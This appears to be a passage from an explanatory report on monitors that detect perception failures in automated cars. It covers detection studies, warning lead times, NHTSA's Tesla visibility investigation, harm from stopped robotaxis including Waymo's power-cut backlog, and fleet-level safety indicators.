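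Li and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained a network with an extra class for unfamiliar objects. Its familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and its examples of unfamiliar objects were cups and skyscrapers. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another test, selecting the features that best detected one unfamiliar set improved detection on that set but worsened it on others. A road monitor trained with pasted-in animals could likewise become good at finding other animals but remain poor at finding a fallen cable.

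Real incidents would provide a stronger test. Developers could freeze a monitor and run it on recordings of later crashes and near misses, such as the failures behind Waymo's recall over motorway construction zones. They would also need many hours of ordinary driving to count false alarms. None of these studies ran such a test.

### How well unfamiliarity predicts errors

A monitor that misses most dangerous perception errors can still be useful. If it catches 30% of them early enough, and the degraded mode prevents harm in half of those cases, it prevents 15% of the harm from such errors. The net benefit is smaller if false alarms also cause harm.

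Perception errors become more common as conditions move away from the training data. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. The runway detector's error rate rose from 20% on ordinary images to between 24% and 32% with the mildest disturbances, and to between 29% and 82% with the strongest. Because the decline is gradual, there is no obvious point at which an image becomes unfamiliar enough to warrant an alarm.

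In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on recordings of real streets in Germany, the United States and Israel. They discarded pixels whose outputs were far, by Mahalanobis distance, from those typical of the predicted class. This greatly reduced misclassification, even on datasets the networks had not trained on, but left more of each image without a label.

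Henriksson and colleagues suggest, as an example of a safety requirement, that the network should still label at least half of the pixels. But a car can't ignore the other half, and may have to treat unlabelled road as occupied. All the recordings used the same 19 classes as the training data, so the study tested new places and cameras but not new kinds of hazard.

In the runway results, the strength of the link between alarms and errors depends heavily on the test images. On ordinary images, the image-property monitor's alarms had a correlation of only about 0.02 with the detector's errors, compared with 0.15 for the logit monitor. If half of the images came from the disturbed sets instead, the image-property monitor's correlation would rise to about 0.19, and the detector would be wrong on 40% of flagged images and 22% of the others. The monitor could detect conditions in which errors were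 more common, but it could hardly pick out individual errors. Scores based on the network's outputs can do better. Vogt and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 for such scores.

An alarm like the image-property monitor's could justify driving more slowly until the fog clears. It would be weak grounds for an emergency stop, because even in this mix the detector was right on 60% of the flagged images.

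## Does the warning come in time?

An alarm can be right about a perception error and still be useless, because the car may have too little road left when it sounds. The monitor has to detect the problem, the car or a person has to decide what to do, and the manoeuvre has to take effect, all before harm occurs:

detection + decision + manoeuvre < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the start of the change and assumes the car keeps its speed. The lead time is the time to harm minus the detection delay, and it must be long enough for both the decision and the manoeuvre.

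### Half a second in fog

A car that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop and covers half the distance it would have covered in that time at speed v. Braking therefore uses up v/(2a) seconds of the time to harm. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 6 m/s², the car brakes for 5 seconds over 75 metres, a distance it would cover in 2.5 seconds without braking.

Suppose fog on a motorway limits visibility to 90 metres, and a stationary lorry comes into sight of a car travelling at 30 m/s. Braking takes 75 of those metres, which leaves 15 metres, or 0.5 seconds, to process the images, collect enough of them for an alarm, choose a driving mode and build up pressure in the brakes. At 10 frames a second, the cameras capture only five frames in that time.

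| Time before braking starts | Distance left | Speed at the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 75 m | 0 km/h |
| 1 s | 60 m | 48 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | 68 km/h |
| 2 s | 30 m | 84 km/h |
| 3 s | 0 m | 108 km/h |

If the car brakes half a second late, it hits the lorry at 48 km/h. The delay uses up 15 metres that the car needed to slow from 48 km/h to a stop. The impact speed is this high because a braking car loses the most speed per metre at the end of the stop.

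Several of the systems described earlier would exceed this budget. Cai and Koutsoukos's monitors took 0.6 to about 1 second on average to detect heavy rain, and the faster of the two large language models in AESOP took 3.1 seconds to choose a response.

A monitor has more time if it reacts to the fog instead of the lorry. If the fog begins 300 metres before the lorry, the time to harm is ten seconds. A monitor that detects the fog within one second leaves the car 270 metres to slow down. If the car slows from 30 m/s to 20 m/s, it can stop in 33 metres, so it has 2.8 seconds to spare when the lorry appears 90 metres ahead. At 30 m/s, it would have 0.5 seconds. The weak score described earlier would still be too slow, because it needed 14 seconds. A sudden hazard, such as a mattress on a clear day, gives no early sign.

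### When a driver has to take over

If the car in the fog relies on a driver who needs three seconds to take over, it covers the whole 90 metres in that time and hits the lorry at full speed. The three-second figure is an assumption. The driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, understand what is wrong and move a foot to the brake, and each step takes longer for someone who has stopped paying attention.

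Giving the driver three seconds at 30 m/s (108 km/h) would require 165 metres of view, or 195 metres if the monitor takes another second to raise the alarm. With only 90 metres of view, the car could drive no faster than 70 km/h with an instant alarm, or 60 km/h with the one-second delay.

The car can also brake during the handover. If it slows at 3 m/s² from the moment the lorry appears and the driver brakes at 6 m/s² after three seconds, the impact speed falls from 108 to 60 km/h. Full braking from the start would avoid the crash without the driver's help, but every false alarm would cause an emergency stop on a motorway.

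An alarm triggered by the fog itself leaves time for a handover. If the fog starts 300 metres before the lorry, the car travels 120 metres during the one second the monitor needs to raise the alarm and the three seconds the driver needs to take over. The driver then has control 180 metres before the lorry, twice the distance at which the lorry becomes visible.

### Predicting lane departures in a simulator

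Researchers measure lead times by recording drives that end in a crash or lane departure and checking how long beforehand the monitor raised an alarm. Stocco and Calzana (2019) did this in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* for SelfOracle, a monitor built around an autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder on normal driving, averaged its reconstruction error over recent frames and fitted the errors with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values. They set the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of normal frames, such as 1%, should exceed it.

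The tests used the Udacity driving simulator and three publicly available networks that steer directly from camera images. The 72 simulations covered three tracks at up to 30 mph, in normal conditions and in rain, snow, fog, changing daylight and combinations of these. Bad weather grew and faded on a one-minute cycle.

In SelfOracle's evaluation, an alarm counted as a success only if it sounded between 80 and 50 frames before the failure, which is about eight to four seconds at the simulator's 10 to 12 frames a second. A later alarm counted as a miss. Overall, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and lane departures, up to six seconds in advance, and raised false alarms in 1% of cases in normal conditions.

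The results for DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, show how much depends on the threshold. These are the figures for one of the better autoencoders:

| | Threshold set for 5% of normal frames | Threshold set for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 76% | 55% |
| False alarms, normal conditions | 4.2% of windows | 0.3% of windows |
| False alarms, unfamiliar conditions | 13.4% of windows | 5.8% of windows |
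| Alarms in unfamiliar conditions followed by a failure | 33% | 37% |

A window lasts almost three seconds, so the looser threshold would cause roughly 50 false alarms an hour in normal conditions and the stricter one about four. Four an hour is still a lot for a car, and the stricter threshold loses more than a quarter of the detections. Stocco and Calzana found that even stricter thresholds bring both the false alarm rate and the detection rate close to zero, which makes the monitor useless.

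About two thirds of the alarms in unfamiliar conditions were false, even though the simulated cars failed often. At the looser threshold, 196 windows preceded a failure and about 2,300 did not. Failures are far rarer on real roads, so a much smaller share of alarms would be true there.

### One, two and three seconds ahead

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with three other monitors. Two of them, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, measure how much several predictions of the steering angle differ. The third, ThirdEye (2022), maps the image areas the steering network responds to most and raises an alarm when these maps look unusual.

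The test drives contained 265 failures in the same simulator, at a constant 30 mph. Some occurred in extreme weather or darkness and others in milder rain, fog or snow. In a third group, the weather was sunny but the researchers' predecessors had deliberately introduced faults into the steering network. The table averages the three groups:

| Monitor | Failures predicted 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Correct alarms, 3 s ahead |
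|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

Every monitor missed more failures when predicting them three seconds ahead than one second ahead. The ensembles would have scored perfectly on a test that covered only the last second before a failure.

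These averages combine groups with very different results. All three ensembles predicted every failure three seconds ahead in extreme weather, but only 70% to 79% in milder weather. SelfOracle did worst with the faulty networks, predicting 41% of their failures three seconds ahead, compared with 87% for the ensemble of ten. This is to be expected, because SelfOracle examines only the images, and the sunny track looked familiar even while the network steered wrongly.

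Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the simulator that treats three seconds of warning as enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. Braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes the distance the car would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds, which leaves 1.9 seconds to respond. That is plenty for an automatic response but too little for a driver who needs three seconds. At 30 m/s, three seconds of warning leaves half a second, as in the fog example.

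The detection rates are probably optimistic too. The researchers compared many configurations and thresholds and reported the best ones on the same drives they had used for the comparison. They highlight that ensembles predicted most failures without any false alarms, but at three seconds ahead, 11% of the largest ensemble's alarms were false. The paper attributes these false alarms to sunny drives in one passage and to anomalous conditions in another, so it is unclear where they occurred. If they came only from sunny drives, the figures leave out unnecessary alarms in rain the car would have handled safely.

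The ensembles were fast enough. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and fifty took 17.7. But each network was only about 4.7 megabytes, and fifty copies of a full perception network would take longer to run. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. If that comparison refers to the smallest ensemble, ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second per image, half the time available in the fog example.

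### From a lane departure to a missed lorry

Cars drift out of their lanes gradually. Stocco and Calzana explain that one inaccurate steering angle rarely matters, and that the car leaves the road after a series of them. During those seconds, the camera view becomes increasingly unusual as the car moves off centre, which gives a monitor something to detect. When a perception network misses a stationary lorry, there may be no such build-up, because the car stays in the middle of its lane until it hits the lorry.

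Grewal and colleagues took the test drives from earlier work and trained new networks for their ensembles, so the ensembles apparently weren't steering the cars whose failures they predicted. The ensembles may have disagreed because the images showed a car in an odd position on the road, which may explain part of their success with the faulty networks. Such disagreement is useful for predicting lane departures but is little help in detecting missed objects.

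The weather in SelfOracle's tests changed gradually, which also favoured early alarms, but a real car can come over a hill straight into low sun. In both studies the monitors processed recorded images, so no car responded to an alarm. The results show how early a monitor could have raised an alarm, but not how many crashes slowing down or stopping would have prevented.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

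The US is investigating Tesla over late and missing warnings on public roads. The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), which, despite its name, is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise at all times. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver. NHTSA calls this monitor the "degradation detection system".

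In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records four earlier crashes, each after a car using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

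Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where the monitor again either missed the poor visibility or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor therefore failed in the same situations as perception, which are the ones it exists to cover. Tesla had built the monitor for poor camera visibility, so these conditions were not unknown-unsafe.

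Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Even in those three, a slightly earlier alert might still have come too late to prevent the crash. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

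The monitor's detection rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes, because they are only some of its failures and exclude drives in which an alert came early enough to prevent a crash. Some crashes may also be missing from the count. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

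### The intervals NHTSA asked for

The agency published no times in seconds for the late alerts, but it has asked for them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, covers nearly every part of the time budget. For the conditions in which FSD hands control to the driver, Tesla has to provide these intervals:

- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises reduced visibility
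- from that recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from the first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until FSD disengages

Tesla also has to describe any braking or steering at or before disengagement, and any conditions that the system can't recognise at all. NHTSA also wants the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare, which would help determine the time to harm, and test data on drivers' reaction times, which would show how much of that time the driver needs. For each crash, it wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and the speed at impact.

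These figures would make it possible to tell three problems apart. If the monitor never detected the glare, it needs a better signal. If it detected the glare but alerted the driver two seconds later, the delay lies in the decision to alert. If the alert came early but the driver overlooked it, a more sensitive monitor wouldn't help. The third possibility matters because a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and what tests it did on drivers' ability to recognise and respond to the alert.

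The letter also asks for counts of true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases for two versions of the monitoring software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each version, it requests the thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data. The detection rate could be calculated from these counts, but not from the crashes.

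Tesla must also list every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, and state whether it caused the system to miss more real cases. On the day of the letter, NHTSA closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That evaluation had given Tesla a reason to make its cars brake less readily. The request is meant to establish whether Tesla accepted later or fewer visibility alarms in return.

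NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system (Electrek, 2026). Radar could detect a vehicle ahead that fog hides from the cameras, which would lengthen the time to harm rather than shorten the detection delay.

### Tesla's position and the August deadline

Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed FSD to detect camera visibility problems and alert drivers, dpa reports in *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026). In a separate investigation of traffic violations, Tesla has argued that it repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene, according to a news report carried by FIPA, a Canadian privacy association. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar by saying that "vision became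 so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA notes that in April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which the company said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The agency has asked for the test results.

Drivers have a duty to watch the road, and a driver who does can see fog and slow down without an alert. But she can't see how well the cameras are working, and glare that barely bothers her may blind a camera. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes didn't know that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether they match what the system can do. They include Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's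 that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims is likely to need more than three seconds to take over.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on false braking, the individual crashes and "Radar Saves Us", according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The requests for the intervals and the error counts kept the original deadline. As of early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor any recall or closure of the case appears to be public. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, and the agency typically completes one within 18 months. For this case, that would be September 2027.

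## When the degraded mode causes harm

A monitor that reacts sooner might have helped the Tesla drivers in fog and glare, but it also raises more false alarms. Each one makes the car slow down, wait for help or stop, often in front of drivers who don't expect it.

### How many false stops a car can afford

A monitor lowers total risk only if

(unsafe situations per hour) × (share caught) × (harm avoided per catch) > (false alarms per hour) × (harm per false alarm)

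Here is an example with invented numbers. A car meets one unsafe situation in 10,000 hours, and its monitor detects half of them in time. Without a response, 10% of these situations would end in a serious crash. Stopping lowers that to 1%, so each detection prevents 0.09 serious crashes on average, which works out to 0.0000045 per hour of driving. One false stop in 10,000 causes a serious crash, for instance because a lorry runs into the stationary car. If the car makes more than 0.045 false stops per hour, or about one every 22 hours, they cause more serious crashes than the monitor prevents.

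Requiring three flagged frames in a row left the fog taxi's monitor with 4.5 false alarms an hour, which is 100 times the acceptable rate if the car stops for each one. The acceptable rate is higher if the car responds more mildly. Suppose that briefly slowing down for a false alarm does a hundredth as much harm as stopping, and that slowing down for a correct alarm prevents 0.03 crashes, compared with 0.09 for stopping. The acceptable rate is then 1.5 false alarms an hour.

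A better perception network makes the limit on false stops stricter. If unsafe situations become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the limit drops to one false stop in 222 hours. A developer who improves the network but keeps the old alarm threshold could therefore have a monitor that does more harm than good.

None of the studies and filings described so far gives all five quantities for a real car. The harm per false alarm is especially hard to estimate because it depends on where the car stops, for how long, and how many other cars stop at the same time. The harm avoided per catch can be negative if the alarm is correct but the response makes the outcome worse.

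### Where and when to stop

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called "minimal risk", because any manoeuvre may end in a safe state. ISO 23793-1 (2024), a standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, sets requirements and test procedures for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, both of which can leave the car standing in traffic.

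If the car stops in its lane on a motorway, the drivers behind have to avoid hitting it. A driver at 65 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 114 metres to stop. At the same speed and with the same reaction time, a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 149 metres. At night, the lorry driver may not realise from that distance that the lights ahead belong to a stationary car.

Driving on to a safer place takes time, during which the car relies on perception that may be failing. Ferreira and Fallahi cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who showed that both the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affect safety after a fault. Whether it is better to stop at once or drive on depends on how badly perception has failed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lay-by is 1 km ahead, which takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h, and a car that stops in its lane would stand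 there for 20 minutes. If standing in the lane carries a crash risk of 1 in 100,000 per minute, the total risk is 1 in 5,000. Driving on is safer if its crash risk stays below about 1 in 360,000 per second. A car with one dirty camera may be well below that limit, while a car that has lost its view of the road ahead is probably above it.

Reaching the shoulder can also require a lane change, which affects the traffic behind. In *Experimental Study of Safety of a Lane Change*, Kojima and Iwase (2022) used a driving simulator to study how a driver behaves when an automated car ahead moves over one lane on a motorway during a minimal risk manoeuvre. They varied the automated car's lane change and braking.

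### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but it injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

The car dragged the person when it moved again, so staying where it was would have been the better response. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026), a survey of incidents in which automated cars stopped badly, instead attributes the additional harm to the car's sudden stop. The car had detected a collision but not that a person was underneath it. A mode rule that ranks pulling over above stopping in place would also have made the car pull over. Such a rule needs an exception for collisions in which the car can't establish where the other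 person is.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because of how Cruise had disclosed the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Teslas standing in live lanes

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show how dangerous a stationary car on a motorway can be, although nobody has publicly established why either car had stopped. On 6 October, at about 9:25 pm, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. According to the Florida Highway Patrol, as reported in WKMG ClickOrlando's *Fatal crash shuts down I-4 in Seminole County* (2025), the driver of an articulated lorry tried to avoid the car but hit it from behind. The impact pushed the car into a second lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a pickup truck hit another stopped 2020 Model 3 on a motorway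 in Mesa, Arizona, killing its driver.

The possible role of driver assistance became public only in August 2026. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* used the place, model, month and time to match the Florida crash to a redacted report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) did the same for the Arizona crash. In both reports, Tesla gave the pre-crash speed as 0 mph and the driver-assistance status as "Verified Engaged".

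These entries don't show that the system stopped the cars. Tesla has to report any crash in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact, and a car can stop in much less time than that. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) points out that Tesla also redacted the description of each crash and the software version. It is therefore unclear whether the cars were using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system.

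Electrek suggests two explanations for the Florida stop. One is phantom braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. That would be a false alarm followed by the most dangerous response. The other is a medical emergency, with the system holding the car in place. In that case, stopping may have been right, but not in the lane. Electrek calls phantom braking the "obvious candidate" but has no evidence from the car that favours it. Tesla has data from the car that could show which explanation is correct.

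### Getting the car moving again

A car that has stopped safely still has to leave. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that regulations require a minimal risk manoeuvre but don't specify how to end the standstill that follows. The car might rejoin traffic or limp to another position, depending on a check of its condition. They consider outside help indispensable, at least while companies are introducing such cars. If that help is slow to arrive, a sensible stop that should have been brief becomes an obstruction.

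### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

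Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars after the rest. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, about two per car. Waymo also says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

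The stops disrupted emergency services and public transport in San Francisco. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others held up public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city considers these figures incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than recording incidents.

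The timing suggests that the backlog doesn't explain everything. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, well over two hours before the surge in requests, found a Waymo car in their way. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which stops new trips but doesn't clear cars already blocking a junction.

Critics disagreed about the cause. Several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo has not given this as a cause, and a large share of the cars eventually drove on, which fits a slow queue for their help better than a complete loss of contact. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called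 it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, rejected the idea that the event was unusual, since California often loses power.

Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, may not have reached a minimal risk condition. Such a system would arguably belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4. He also observed robotaxis blocking one another, so that an operator might have to free one car before another could move. Software that handles each request separately wouldn't find the right order for freeing them.

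### A queue of waiting cars

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars are on the road during a power cut. Each car requests help after every 10 minutes of driving, and each of the 25 operators takes 30 seconds to answer a request.

Together, the operators can answer 50 requests a minute. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 80 a minute, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing once 300 cars are standing still and the other 500 send only 50 requests a minute. The average wait is then 300 / 50 = 6 minutes, although each answer takes only half a minute.

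The operators could keep up with about 525 cars, of which 25 would be receiving an answer at any moment. Every car beyond that number would add one more stationary car. About 190 cars would be stopped after ten minutes and 260 after twenty. A company that took 55 minutes to react, about as long as Waymo took to suspend service after its surge, would have nearly the full 300 stopped.

Fairly modest changes would almost eliminate the queue:

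| Change | Cars standing still |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 50 operators instead of 25 | about 40 |
| 15 seconds per answer | about 20 |
| One request per 20 minutes of driving | about 20 |
| 400 cars on the road | about 20 |

The real situation was less orderly. A car that has received its answer may be stuck behind one that is still waiting, so 50 answers a minute may free far fewer than 50 cars. Traffic jams can also produce new requests.

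KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026. But SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, says Waymo declined at a hearing that month to disclose its ratio of operators to cars. Nobody outside the company can calculate the shortfall during the power cut without knowing how many operators were on duty and how long they took per answer.

### When the whole fleet stops at once

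Asking for help is a good response for a single car at a dark junction, because the wait is short, other drivers can get past, and a mistaken "go" could cause a crash. It fails when hundreds of cars need help at once, because they all share the same operators and road space.

Such an overload is hard to foresee from ordinary operation. Suppose the same 800 cars normally each request help once per 100 minutes of driving. That makes about eight requests a minute, which keeps only four of the 25 operators busy. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the 50 requests needed to occupy every operator would practically never arrive in one minute. A planner who assumed independence would conclude that the company had far too many operators. But a power cut makes all the cars request help ten times as often at once, which uses up the spare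 capacity.

Drift is particularly likely to make many cars stop at once, because the cars in a fleet run the same perception network with the same alarm thresholds and mode rule. Fog or snow that triggers an alarm in one car will probably trigger it in most cars nearby. Tandon and colleagues describe severe weather in Austin in 2024, when several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Around ten robotaxis also stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. The survey collects incidents from news reports and public records, so it can't show how often such stops happen or how many crashes they prevent.

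The single-car risk condition does not account for this effect because it treats the harm per false alarm as fixed. One stopped car on a wide street delays a few drivers, but a hundred can cut off a fire station. If the harm per stop grows in proportion to the number of cars already stopped, doubling the number of stops roughly quadruples the total harm. A monitor can meet the condition for each car and still make the city less safe when a storm stops many cars at once.

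A fleet therefore needs responses that no single car can make, such as reducing the number of cars on the road before the queue forms. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as having a power cut. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the queue example, this means fewer requests per car, which works as well as answering twice as fast and needs no extra staff.

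But the confirmation step was also a safeguard. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car that treats the dark signal as a four-way stop could disobey an officer. A remote assistant might notice the officer in the camera images. If the cars stop requesting confirmation at every dark signal, Waymo avoids the queue but loses that check, unless the cars can recognise the junctions where they still need help.

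## Fleet monitoring, proof and regulation

No single car could have detected the surge in requests during the San Francisco power cut, because each car had data only on its own requests. Slow drift can be just as hard to detect from one car's data. Suppose cargo bikes become popular in a city, and the share of cyclists a perception network misses rises from 1% to 1.3% over a year. A car that passes 40 cyclists a day then misses one about every two days instead of every two and a half. The car doesn't detect any of these misses, and its monitor raises no alert if cargo bikes look enough like ordinary ones. A fleet of a thousand such cars passes 40,000 cyclists a day, which is enough for the company to measure the change, provided it finds out which ones the network missed.

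### From recordings to an alarm

The company can check after a drive whether the network was right, which the car cannot do while moving. People can label the recordings, as can software that is too slow to run in a car, and both can use later frames. For example, a cyclist whom the network missed at 50 metres is usually unmistakable at 10 metres, and the software can trace her back through the earlier images.

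The company has to choose some of the recordings at random. If cars upload only scenes in which a monitor raised an alarm, the sample leaves out every scene in which the network was wrong but no monitor raised an alarm.

Suppose labellers check a random sample of 14,000 cyclists a week, a number that one car would take almost a year to pass. With a true miss rate of 1%, the weekly figure has a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. If the company sets its alarm at 1.2%, it gets a false alarm about once every two years. If the true rate rises to 1.3%, the company has an 85% chance of noticing in any given week. A company that tracks 100 such figures, each with the same false-alarm rate, averages nearly one false alarm a week. Tests that add up evidence over time, such as CUSUM, also work on weekly figures. They assume independent samples, and samples from different cars and days come closer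 to that than successive video frames do.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for driverless vehicles, calls such a figure a safety performance indicator if it has a bound and supports a particular claim in the safety case. A safety case, as Hodge and colleagues describe it, combines documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments that the system meets its safety requirements. When an indicator leaves its bound, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even if nobody has crashed. A robotaxi company might use indicators like these, with invented bounds:

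| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| The network rarely misses cyclists within 50 metres | Share missed in the weekly sample | At most 1.2% |
| The monitor catches most serious perception errors | Share of labelled errors with an alarm in time | At least 90% |
| False stops cause less harm than the monitor prevents | False stops per 1,000 hours | At most 45 |
| Cars stay out of closed lanes | Entries into closed lanes | 0 |

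The second indicator measures the monitor itself, which a car can't do on the road. The limit on false stops comes from the earlier example, in which stopping falsely more than once every 22 hours did more harm than good.

### The update loop

Once an indicator leaves its bound, the company can go through these steps:

1. It narrows the ODD, for instance by keeping cars off certain roads or out of heavy rain.
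2. Engineers look for the cause and collect more recordings of the situations involved.
3. They retrain the network or change the software that uses its output.
4. Testers who didn't build the new version try it on the new cases and on all the old ones.
5. The company installs it in a few cars, compares their indicators with the rest of the fleet, and then updates the other cars.
6. It widens the ODD again and revises the safety case.

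Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan much of this before deployment, in an update strategy that covers the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the problem.

Narrowing the ODD comes first because it is quick. After the flood in San Antonio, all affected Waymo cars received new restrictions the same day, according to NHTSA. New software takes longer and carries risks of its own.

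### When the update brings its own errors

A retrained network can make fewer errors overall but more in the conditions that matter most. Suppose a test set contains 14,000 cyclists, 700 of them at night. The old network misses 1% of all cyclists and 2% of those at night, while the new one misses 0.9% and 4%. The number missed at night has doubled from 14 to 28, but anyone who compares only the overall rates, without counting night cyclists separately, will approve the new network.

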